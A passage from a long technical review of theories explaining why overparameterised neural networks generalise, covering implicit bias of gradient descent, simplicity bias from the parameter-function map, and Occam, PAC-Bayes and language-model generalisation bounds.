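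Flatness still has some value in their results. With the data held constant, SAM and smaller batches gave flatter minima and better test accuracy, and solutions that fitted extra wrong labels were sharper than ordinary ones. But during grokking the minima became steadily sharper as test accuracy rose. Their method underestimates the size of curved valleys, although the differences on image data were far larger than its errors. Flatness seems useful for comparing solutions for the same data set, but it doesn't seem to be the property that makes a solution generalise.

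### Training without gradient noise

*Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested whether generalisation depends on the noise from small batches by computing every step from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at once. With random alterations of the images, an 18-layer network trained this way reached 95.68% accuracy on held-out images, comparable to a strong SGD baseline that also used random alterations. Even without those alterations, when the training steps contained no randomness, accuracy was above 95%.

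Ordinary full-batch training gave sharp models that neither trained nor generalised well, so Geiping and colleagues used more steps, strictly limited the size of each gradient, and added a penalty to the loss that imitates a known effect of SGD. Because SGD takes steps of finite length, its path differs slightly from the one determined by the loss alone. To a good approximation, it lowers the loss plus τ/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradients, where τ is the step size. This extra term favours regions where the loss is nearly level for every batch.

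The experiment therefore rules out the claim that random batches are necessary for good generalisation. It leaves open whether some bias in the training is necessary, because the penalty replaced the bias of SGD instead of eliminating it. It also does not affect the results on smallest norm, maximum margin and low rank, since none of them depends on noise.

### The step from linear models to deep networks

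The weak point of this view is that its theorems are about simpler models than the networks people use. The proofs cover linear models, products of matrices and a few special networks, and they often assume infinitely small training steps and initial weights close to zero. No theorem shows that gradient descent on a deep image classifier ends at a function that generalises. Two studies from 2026 try to narrow this gap with measurements.

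Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimate the hidden penalty from the training itself. If training settles where the loss still has a slope, something must be balancing that slope, and they look for the penalty whose own slope matches it best. The method can also use individual training steps. In cases with a known answer, it recovered the penalty that Ali and colleagues derived for early stopping and the one that comes from finite step sizes. For dropout in deep networks, the team tried a simple penalty on the squared weights, which theory supports for linear models. This penalty accounted for only a small part of dropout's effect, and networks retrained with it in place of dropout did not match the originals on test data.

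In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) examined how much a trained network depends on its starting weights. They trained nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and varied only the scale of the random starting weights, from 0.1 to 2.5. With plain SGD, a small step size and batches of 128, every network fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 made almost no difference. The spread in test accuracy was only 4.3 points with Adam and zero with a standard, well-tuned SGD recipe, which reached 94.2%.

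Their explanation resembles the leftover (0.8, −0.4) in the two-weight example. In a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes a² − b², so a trace of the initial weights survives. Weight decay erases this trace exponentially. The finite steps of SGD also erase it, but at a rate proportional to the square of the step size divided by the batch size, so very slowly when steps are small and batches are large. On real networks, the influence of the initial weights faded roughly in line with these rates rather than with the number of passes through the data. Das and colleagues present the rates as an organising principle, not a theorem about deep networks, and they tested only one family of networks on one data set.

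These results support the view only in part. Networks with the same architecture and a nearly perfect fit to the same images differed by 26 points in accuracy on new ones, so the training procedure does select among solutions that fit. But plain gradient descent with small steps, the case closest to the theorems, was the least reliable at finding solutions that generalise. Good results required small initial weights, an adaptive method, or larger steps with weight decay. Even the worst of these networks, at 58.6%, was 49 points above the 10% expected from guessing. All the runs shared an architecture, a data set and some form of gradient descent, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed to those 49 points.

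## The view that the architecture makes simple functions more likely

According to a second view, much of the bias shared by all the runs in Das and colleagues' experiment is present before training starts, because far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. Choosing at random among the settings that fit the training data would therefore usually give a simple function.

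Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, base the argument on the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with them. Many settings give the same function. The volume hypothesis is the claim that settings that generalise well fill most of the space occupied by settings that fit the training data.

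### Counting weight settings

Counting the possible weight settings of a small network shows how the architecture could make simple functions more likely. The network has 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units, and an output whose sign gives a yes-or-no answer. It has no bias terms, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit has 10 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so the network has 220 weights and 3²²⁰ possible settings, or about 10¹⁰⁵.

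To compute a function that needs only two hidden units, we can give two units the right weights and set the outgoing weights of the other 18 to zero. The 180 incoming weights of those 18 units then have no effect, so each can take any of its three values. At least 3¹⁸⁰ settings, or about 10⁸⁶, therefore compute the function. If a function needs all 20 units, none of the weights are free to vary in this way. We can still reorder the units without changing the output, which gives roughly 20! settings, or about 10¹⁸. The two-unit function has more than 10⁶⁷ times as many.

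However, complicated functions are so numerous that together they still take up most of the space. In a random setting, each outgoing weight has a one in three chance of being zero, so typically about 13 of the 20 units are active. Only about one setting in four million has two or fewer active units.

The training data change this balance. Suppose the labels come from a two-unit function. Fixing 40 of the 220 weights is enough to compute it, so at least 3⁻⁴⁰ of all settings, or about one in 10¹⁹, compute it and therefore fit every example. A setting with a true error of 10% or more fits a random example with probability at most 0.9, and n examples with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. After 500 examples, on average, fewer than one such setting still fits all the data for every 6,000 correct ones. If we then pick a fitting setting at random, its error will almost certainly be below 10%. The classical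 argument requires that none of the bad functions among all 3²²⁰ settings fit the data, which would take about 2,400 examples for the same assurance.

### Random networks on yes-or-no functions

Nobody can count the weight settings that produce each function in a realistic network, but researchers can draw weights at random and record which functions they produce. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with a network of seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the team checked that the network can express almost all of them. If all were equally likely, ten billion random settings would almost certainly all produce different functions.

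Some functions came up again and again. A function's probability was roughly inversely proportional to its rank by frequency, a pattern called Zipf's law, which gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89. If the law holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation because ten billion samples can directly cover only about ten.

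The common functions were also simple, meaning that they have short descriptions. The ideal measure of this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a chosen programming language. No program can compute it for every object, so the team used a stand-in based on Lempel–Ziv compression. They wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, its outputs on all the inputs in numerical order, and counted the chunks that the method needs to build the string. They averaged the counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7 to get the complexity. An average of 12 chunks gives a complexity of 84, and a constant string has complexity 7 by definition.

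Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, use a simple example to illustrate why short descriptions should be common. A machine runs programs written as strings of bits and ignores everything after an end marker. If all strings have 100 bits, a program that takes up 20 of them, including the marker, leaves 80 free. That program therefore appears in 2⁸⁰ strings, or 2⁻²⁰ of the total, while a 60-bit program appears in only 2⁻⁶⁰ of the total. A random string is thus more likely to contain a given short program than a given long one, even though every string is equally likely. This difference disappears if we remove the unused bits, so that each program appears exactly once.

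For maps in general, Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived a similar bound, which Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to networks:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) is its approximate complexity. The constants a and b depend on the map from weights to functions but not on f. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of about a thousand. The bound requires the map to be simple to describe and non-linear, and to send many inputs to the same output. It does not prove that a map is biased, because it allows simple functions to be rare too. The evidence for bias in networks comes from the samples, in which every function with a high probability had a low complexity. Other measures of complexity, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave a similar pattern.

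A similar pattern appeared in a four-layer convolutional network with random weights on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, though the team had to approximate the probabilities. Buzaglo and colleagues report that Teney and colleagues, who studied random fully connected networks in 2024, also found a bias towards simple functions by several measures.

### Making the bias weaker

These results show that the bias exists, but good generalisation could still come from some other property of the networks. Testing this requires changing the bias and seeing whether the test error changes with it. ReLU networks are unsuitable because the scale of their random weights has little effect on which functions are likely. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, instead used tanh, an S-shaped activation that levels off at −1 and 1. With small random weights, a tanh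 network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Above a certain scale, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and complicated functions become much more likely.

The team trained ten-layer networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, which can be combined in 128 ways. They trained each network on 64 of these combinations until it fitted them perfectly, then tested it on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit such a training set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, networks with starting weights of scale 1 made far fewer test errors than networks with starting weights of scale 8, which is deep in the chaotic regime. The scale-1 networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the scale-8 networks usually learned more complicated ones.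 Both did badly on very complicated targets.

Mingard and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The prior is P(f), the probability that random weights produce f before training. The likelihood is 1 if f fits the training data and 0 if it doesn't. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to the fitting functions and rescaled to add up to 1. A function with error ε has an average likelihood of (1 − ε)^m over training sets of m examples, so inaccurate functions become unlikely, as they did in the 220-weight network.

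The number of functions at each level of complexity also matters. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and random networks are spread about evenly over the levels. This is close to what the team found at scale 1. At scale 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. If P(f) fell as 2^(−0.8K), for example, the total probability of a level would grow as 2^(0.2K), and functions of complexity 120 would together be about a million times as likely as those of complexity 20.

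In another experiment the team discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. All the learners did best when this limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the error of the learner that chose at random grew steadily, while the scale-1 network's error hardly changed. The network's soft bias towards simplicity made the limit unnecessary, although the network could express almost any function.

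The scale of the starting weights in these experiments also determines where training begins, which can itself affect the result, as Das and colleagues found. Mingard and colleagues address this problem well for the small networks. They used the prior and an approximate likelihood, without any training runs, to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be. The predictions matched the main trends over 1,000 runs at both scales. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights again gave more complicated random functions and worse test results, but the likelihood was too hard to compute, so these results don't separate the effect of the prior from the effect of where training begins.

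### The narrow-teacher theorem

Buzaglo and colleagues turned the counting argument into a theorem about a procedure they call Guess and Check. It draws random weight settings until one fits every training example, and keeps that one. The theorem assumes that some narrow network, the teacher, gives the correct label for every input. The student, whose weights are drawn at random, has the same depth as the teacher but wider layers.

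Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the same function as the teacher. With probability at least 1 − δ, the student that Guess and Check returns has an error below ε if the number of examples exceeds

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

This is because the procedure needs about 1/p guesses on average to find the teacher's function, and it may stop sooner at another function that fits. In effect, it chooses from a list of about 1/p functions drawn independently of the data, so the classical argument for finite classes applies to this short list instead of to every function the student can represent.

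It remains to show that p is not too small. Suppose each weight takes one of Q values, zero among them, all equally likely. Let w_l be the width of the teacher's layer l and W_l the width of the student's. For a fully connected network,

ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q × the sum over layers of (w_l × W_(l−1) + w_l).

Each teacher unit needs a counterpart in the student. The counterpart must have the right added constant and the right incoming weights from all W_(l−1) units of the layer below, and most of those weights must be zero. All other weights can take any value. In the 220-weight network, which has no added constants, this gives 2 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 40 fixed weights, as before.

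For two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units, the student has a million connecting weights. A teacher with 50 units per layer has 2,500, and the count in the bound is about 50,000. The count falls to 4,500 if every student unit also has a multiplier, as in batch normalisation, because setting that multiplier to zero switches off the whole unit. The learner doesn't need to know the teacher, so the guarantee applies with the narrowest teacher that exists. A similar result holds for convolutional networks, with channels (the parallel image filters in a layer) in place of units.

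The assumptions are restrictive. The labels must be free of noise, and the activation must give zero for an input of zero. In a fully connected network, a teacher whose first layer is narrower than the input cannot depend on some directions of the input. Buzaglo and colleagues give a version for data that the teacher fits imperfectly, but its requirement grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Above all, nobody knows whether narrow teachers exist for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match actual results on ImageNet. For ResNet18, which has an error of about 30%, the teacher could have at most an eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 weights. For the larger ResNet50, with an error of about 25%, it could have at most a twentieth as many channels, or about 159,000 weights. A network of that size can compute quite complicated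 functions, but the teacher would have to label every image correctly, which no known network does.

### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The counting argument fails if weights can be any real number in an interval, because the probability that a random weight is exactly zero is then zero. For such weights, Buzaglo and colleagues have a result only for two-layer networks, and it requires the data to be at least a certain distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. In October 2026, Madhow and Wang extended the argument in *Deep lifts* to ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly from −M to M.

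Madhow and Wang's proof embeds the small network in the large one in a way that tolerates small errors. The weights that copy the small network may vary within a narrow interval around their original values. The extra units have strongly negative biases and receive almost no input from the copied part, so ReLU sets their output to zero. The weights leaving the extra units can therefore take any value from −M to M. Madhow and Wang call such an embedding a deep lift, and the deep lifts of one small network fill a sizeable volume of weight space.

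The theorem concerns functions with numerical outputs and counts a prediction as wrong if it is off by more than a fixed tolerance. Suppose a network of width w and depth d matches the true function to within half the tolerance. Then a large network of width W and depth D, drawn at random from all those that fit n examples to within the tolerance, is wrong on new inputs with a probability of at most about

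wdWD / n,

up to logarithms and factors for the numbers of inputs and outputs. The factor d appears because small changes to the weights can build up from layer to layer, so the intervals must be narrower in a deeper network. For small networks that resist such changes, the bound is better.

The large network has about W²D weights, so the theorem improves on simply counting weights if w × d is well below W. For example, with W = 1,000, D = 20, w = 10 and d = 3, wdWD is 600,000, compared with 20 million weights. Even so, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would take six million examples before we include the constants. The bound also gets worse as the large network grows, so it limits the harm from making a network too large but does not explain why larger networks often do better in practice.

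The result also extends to wrong labels, which is more surprising. An adversary may look at the inputs, choose m of the n labels and change each by a limited amount, and the large network must still fit all n labels. Madhow and Wang show that its predictions are still close to the true function, with an error of at most about W(wD + m)d/n. The proof adds narrow spikes to the small network, each of which makes the output match one corrupted label and hardly changes it elsewhere. This requires somewhat wider layers, larger permitted weights and inputs that do not cluster too tightly. The proof uses the spikes only to show that a good fitting network exists, and the random network need not contain them.

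If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the guarantee levels off at about that share times the network's width, W. For a network 1,000 units wide, it is vacuous unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. Even then, it applies only over a range of sample sizes and only to networks whose depth grows in proportion to the number of examples. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on partly random labels tolerated much more noise.

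### Measuring the effective dimension

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory is an older approach to the same redundancy. Its central quantity is the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that randomly drawn weights assign to the training labels, averaged over all weight settings. For n examples it is about

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the lowest average loss the model can reach. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, describes how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as we demand a lower loss. If the loss rises as the square of each weight's distance from its best value, every weight contributes one half. An ordinary model with k weights then has λ = k/2. But if two weights affect the output only through their product, and the best product is zero, the pair contributes one half instead of one. For neural networks 2λ can therefore be well below the number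 of weights, and it serves as an effective dimension.

The formula can also be used to compare separate regions of weight space. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 higher than another's but a λ lower by 10. The first region has the lower free energy, and so most of the probability, until 0.01 × n exceeds 10 × ln n, at about 9,100 examples. Beyond that, the second region, which is more complicated and more accurate, has most of the probability. But the formula holds in the limit of many examples for a model of constant size, and overparameterised networks often have more weights than examples.

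Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, use related mathematics to get a result for a finite number of examples. They also choose at random among the settings that fit the data exactly. They prove that the true error of the chosen setting is exactly zero, with probability 1, once the number of examples reaches

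(dimension of the whole weight space) − (dimension of the set of correct settings) + 1.

For example, suppose a model with two weights, a and b, predicts a × b × x when the true rule is 3x. The weight space has two dimensions, but the correct settings, those with ab = 3, form a one-dimensional curve, so two examples are enough. In a wide network with many idle weights, the correct settings can have a very high dimension, and the required number of examples can be far below the number of weights. Yoshida and colleagues report cases in which enlarging the network leaves the required number of examples unchanged or even reduces it.

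The error can be exactly zero because the theorem assumes analytic functions, which are so smooth that a wrong function can agree with the right one only on a negligible set of inputs. A new random example therefore rules out any given wrong function with certainty. The assumption holds for tanh but not for ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The labels must also be exact, noise-free real numbers, which contain much more information than a class label. If the weights are only close to an exact fit, the theorem still gives a small error with high probability.

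### From random weights to trained networks

The bias comes from the architecture together with a distribution over its weights, not from the architecture alone. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by changing only the scale of a network's random weights, and the programs with an end marker lost it altogether when each program appeared only once. It isn't obvious which distribution represents training. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the weights of trained networks and found a variance about ten times smaller than they had assumed. With the measured values, their error guarantee rose above 50%, which is no better than guessing between two classes. They suggest that SGD may add a useful bias that random sampling lacks.

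These theorems all concern random sampling, which nobody uses to train large networks. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that, among the settings that fit the training data, the share with a high error on new data shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so an algorithm that generalises badly must favour a very small share of them. Gradient descent could do so, because it follows a path from its starting point and does not weigh solutions by volume. In the linear model with two weights, every function has exactly one setting, so redundancy creates no preference, yet gradient descent from zero still picks the solution of smallest norm. The bias from the architecture is therefore distinct from the bias from gradient descent, and a deep network may have both. Only experiments that compare sampled networks with trained ones can show how much each contributes.

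Mingard and colleagues aim to explain why overparameterised networks generalise at all, and they treat why some generalise better than others as a separate question. They think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the initial preference for simplicity. Their explanation also relies on an assumption about the data, namely that real tasks have simple solutions.

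## The view that ordinary learning theory already explains it

Buzaglo and colleagues got their guarantee by applying the classical argument for finite classes to a short list of likely functions. A third view is that this kind of reasoning is enough to explain generalisation. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterised models are not specific to neural networks, and that they conflict only with measures of a whole class of functions, such as the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, not with learning theory in general. Wilson thinks researchers overlooked other results, some decades old, that give more weight to functions that seemed likely before anyone saw the data.

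### Soft preferences in simple models

Wilson's recipe is a flexible class of functions with a soft preference for simple ones. His main example is a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, that may include very high powers of x. Training minimises the mismatch with the data plus the penalty

w₀² + γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …, where γ is greater than 1.

With γ = 10, the penalty on a coefficient of x⁴ is a thousand times the penalty on the same coefficient of x, so the fit uses high powers only where the data require them. In Wilson's demonstration, a polynomial of order 150 gave reasonable fits to both simple and complicated curves, yet it could also fit pure noise perfectly. Zhang and colleagues had found both behaviours in deep networks.

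Wilson also repeats their experiment with partly wrong CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions defined by a formula (the kernel) for how closely the outputs at any two inputs should agree. The Gaussian process fitted every training label, and its test performance, like the networks', got steadily worse as the share of wrong labels rose.

Wilson uses a linear model to study double descent, with each feature equal to the right answer plus random noise. As he added features, the test error peaked near the interpolation threshold and then fell. He explains the fall with the effective dimensionality, which is the sum of λ/(λ + α) over all directions in weight space, where λ is the curvature of the loss in a direction and α is a constant. A direction with λ far above α adds almost 1 to the sum and one with λ far below α adds almost nothing, so the sum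 roughly counts the directions that the data determine. The effective dimensionality rose up to the threshold and fell beyond it, both in the linear model and in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR.

These examples are good evidence that the phenomena are not unique to deep learning, but they don't show that deep networks generalise for the same reason as the polynomial. Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference for low powers into the loss, whereas nobody writes such a preference into a network. Wilson accepts that the polynomial's regularisation differs from a network's, and that researchers are only beginning to understand how a network's size affects its regularisation.

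Wilson also names three properties that set deep networks apart. The first is representation learning. Most other models combine fixed features of the input, while a network learns its features and so learns which inputs to treat as similar. Two photographs of faces turned to the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, but a network trained to predict the angle can learn to represent them alike, and can then predict an angle far from any in its training data. The second is mode connectivity. Separate training runs end at different weights, but simple curves of almost zero training loss connect them, even though the networks along a curve give different predictions on new inputs. The third is relative universality. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, work well on many kinds of data, and a model trained only to continue text can make competitive forecasts of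 numerical time series. He notes that other methods share the first two properties to some extent.

### The Occam bound

The formal part of Wilson's case rests on a small change to the finite-class bound. That bound allows a total probability of failure δ and in effect divides it equally among all the functions. The Occam bound, which Wilson calls the countable hypothesis bound, gives each function h its own share, P(h) × δ. We can choose any values for P(h), as long as we do so before seeing the data and they add up to at most 1.

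We set Hoeffding's limit for a single function, exp(−2nε²), equal to that function's share, P(h) × δ, and solve for ε:

ε(h) = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The chance that at least one function exceeds its limit is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. So every limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ, including the limit for whichever function training picks. A function with a large share has a tight limit, and adding unlikely functions to the class barely loosens the limits for the likely ones.

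To turn this into a statement about simplicity, we write each function as a string of bits, in a code where no string is the beginning of another. Let K(h) be the length of the string for h. If we toss a coin repeatedly and write down the results as bits, they begin with the string for h with probability 2^(−K(h)). They can begin with only one string in the code, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, and we can use them as P(h). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

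gap ≤ √( (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The smallest possible K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity, but the size of any compressed file that reproduces the function also gives a valid bound, as long as the decompression method does not depend on the data.

Suppose a network compresses to 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes), with 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05. Then K(h) ln 2 is about 6,931 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the gap is at most √(6,934 / 100,000), or about 0.26. If the compressed network gets 5% of its training examples wrong, its true error is at most about 31%, with 95% confidence. The finite-class bound for the network with 1.65 million weights was about 19, whereas the number of weights before compression doesn't appear in the new bound.

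The bound is valid even if the preference for short descriptions is wrong, but it is loose if the true pattern has no short description in our code.

### Real labels and random labels

The same class of networks can have a small bound on real labels and a vacuous one on random labels. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, so specifying one takes about 166,000 bits. A description of a function that fits all the labels also describes the labels, because anyone with the images can run the function and read them off. At most 2^K functions have descriptions of K bits or fewer, so for almost all labellings, no function that fits has a description much shorter than 166,000 bits. A description even 20 bits shorter exists for fewer than one labelling in a million. With K at 166,000, the bound on the gap is about 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be, because a network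 trained on random labels can only guess on new images.

Real labels, unlike random ones, follow patterns, so a function that predicts most of them may have a description far shorter than a list of the labels. Description length thus answers a challenge from Zhang and colleagues to find a precise measure by which a huge network is simple on natural data but not on random data.

The bound is less useful when a network fits noisy labels exactly. Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong, with every wrong class equally likely. Recording the errors takes about 0.79 bits per example, so a function that fits all 50,000 labels needs at least about 39,000 bits. The bound on the gap is then at least 0.52. More data won't help, because the number of errors to record grows in proportion to the number of examples. A network that fits every label might have a true error close to the minimum of 10%, but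 this bound could never be used to show it. Ordinary learning theory therefore explains why the ability to fit noise is harmless, but it is much less able to explain why fitting noise often does so little damage.

### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single function to a probability distribution over weights (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). We choose a distribution P, the prior, before seeing the data. After training we choose another, Q, concentrated on weights that work well. Each prediction uses weights drawn at random from Q. McAllester's version of the bound, from 1999, limits the average gap under Q to

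√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how much more specific Q is than P. If Q puts all its probability on one function h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the result is nearly the Occam bound.

A spread-out Q takes fewer bits to specify because it fixes each weight only as precisely as necessary. Consider 1,000 weights, each of which can take 1,024 values that are equally likely under P. Specifying one exact setting takes 10 bits per weight, or 10,000 bits in all. If each weight can take any of 32 neighbouring values without harm, Q can spread over those 32, which saves 5 bits per weight. The total falls to 5,000 bits and, with 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap falls from 0.26 to 0.19. A flat minimum is therefore simple in one precise sense, which is that its weights can be specified in fewer bits.

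Q can also be the prior restricted to the weight settings that fit all the training data. KL(Q‖P) is then ln(1/p), where p, called the marginal likelihood, is the probability that weights drawn at random from the prior fit the data. The error guarantee of Valle Pérez and colleagues is of this kind, so their theory and Wilson's overlap.

### Non-vacuous bounds for image classifiers

Until 2017 nobody had obtained a non-vacuous bound for a modern network with more weights than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, began with a network trained by SGD and searched for a distribution of weights around it that made the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. On a two-class version of MNIST, they guaranteed an error of at most 16.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Zhou and colleagues then used compression to obtain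 a bound for ImageNet, but it only guaranteed an error of at most 96.5%.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further. They started from random weights and let training move them only along a limited number of random directions in weight space, so a few numbers determined the whole network. They then rounded those numbers to a handful of values and stored common values in fewer bits. Their best bound on MNIST came from a network that took up 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits.

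| Data set | Error from guessing | Best earlier bound | Lotfi and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90% | 46.5% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 89.9% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

(The third and fourth columns use priors that do not depend on the training data. All the bounds hold with 95% confidence.)

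The 16.6% for CIFAR-10, which Wilson cites to show how tight such bounds can be, comes from the last column, where the team first trained a network on part of the data and used it as the starting point for the prior. The bound then covers only what the network learns from the rest of the data, which is almost nothing. Lotfi and colleagues themselves point out that this amounts to measuring the error on held-out examples and does not explain how the network came to generalise. The 58.2% figure is the relevant one for explaining generalisation. It is far better than guessing, but far above the error of a few per cent that good networks reach.

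The bounds respond correctly to changes in the data and architecture. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network was more compressible than a fully connected one with the same 500,000 weights, and had a better bound. Shuffling the pixels reversed the order. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100%. Replacing SGD with full-batch training hardly changed the results. The best bounds for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 were 74.7% and 75.3%.

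The evidence on network size is mixed. Wilson holds that larger networks are more compressible after training, which would explain why they generalise better. In the 2022 work, however, the bounds were better for networks with fewer weights, which Lotfi and colleagues list as a limitation. They suspect that better compression methods might reverse this result.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, a critique of measures computed on trained networks, raise a different problem. A good network fits its training data almost perfectly, but the compressed networks behind these bounds do not. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, as Zhang and Louis added training data, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, while the complexity term KL(Q‖P) stayed almost the same. In their view, the bound may reflect the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalises.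 The ImageNet figures fit this criticism. Lotfi and colleagues reached a compressed size of 46.3 kilobytes there, for which the Occam formula allows a gap of about 0.32 between training and test error. An error bound above 90% therefore means that the compressed network gets most of its training images wrong.

The marginal-likelihood bound did better in Zhang and Louis's tests, ranking MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty and rising smoothly with the share of wrong labels. However, Louis helped develop the bound, and he and Zhang compute it with a Gaussian process, which cannot capture feature learning or the optimiser's effect.

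### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its loss on a token is −ln of the probability it gave to that token, measured in nats. The bounds are difficult to apply here because the loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a document depend on one another.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues dealt with the first difficulty by smoothing, which mixes a small share α of uniform guessing into each prediction. If there are V possible tokens, the loss then cannot exceed ln(V/α). They avoided the second difficulty by treating whole documents as the examples, and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion weights. But a language model typically has hundreds of times more weights than training documents,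 so they had to shrink the model more than a hundredfold, which severely damaged its performance.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derived bounds by counting tokens instead of documents as data points, using an inequality for dependent sequences. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened these bounds by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token.

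This last bound limits the average loss the model would have if each token in the training text were redrawn from the true distribution of language, given the original text before it. It does not directly cover new documents or the quality of text that the model writes. It applies to the model after smoothing and quantisation (rounding each weight to a few bits).

The loss can exceed the original model's training loss by at most

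C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (the increase in training loss from quantisation).

Σ measures the variation in the loss, and the complexity C is almost exactly the number of weights per training token, times the bits per weight, times ln 2. Compute-optimal models, which give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, have about one weight for every 20 tokens, so at 3 bits per weight C is about 0.1. With 50,000 possible tokens, Finzi and colleagues put the four terms at roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, a total of about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens. The guaranteed loss is therefore about 3.8 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 45, compared with about 11 nats for guessing uniformly among all 50,000.

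The team evaluated the bound on Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion weights, but left out the largest because it failed to quantise properly. The bound improved with model size, but only because the terms for variation and quantisation, which are small, shrank. The two largest terms stay constant as long as the numbers of tokens and bits per weight are fixed.

To show that complexity also falls, they estimated how much information a model takes in during training. If a sender and a receiver train identical copies of the model on the training text as it is sent, each token takes as many nats to send as the model's loss on it at that moment. Subtracting the nats needed to send the same text with the finished model from this total gives an approximate upper limit on the information in that model. For the Pythia models, this limit grew roughly with the square root of the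 number of weights, more slowly than the data. The resulting bounds were looser than the quantisation bounds at these sizes, but improved faster with scale.

These guarantees are impressive, but they bear only indirectly on the original puzzle. A language model with 20 tokens per weight is not overparameterised in the usual sense, and C is little more than a count of its weights. The argument is therefore close to the finite-class argument, which works here because there are more tokens than weights. A similar guarantee for an image network that has thirty weights per example and fits every label would still require the stronger kind of compression.

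### Where uniform guarantees fail

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) question whether any bound based on uniform convergence can explain why networks trained by gradient descent generalise. Uniform convergence means that training error and true error are close for every function in a class at once. The natural way to tighten such a bound is to restrict the class to the functions that training produces, but they constructed a case where even this fails.

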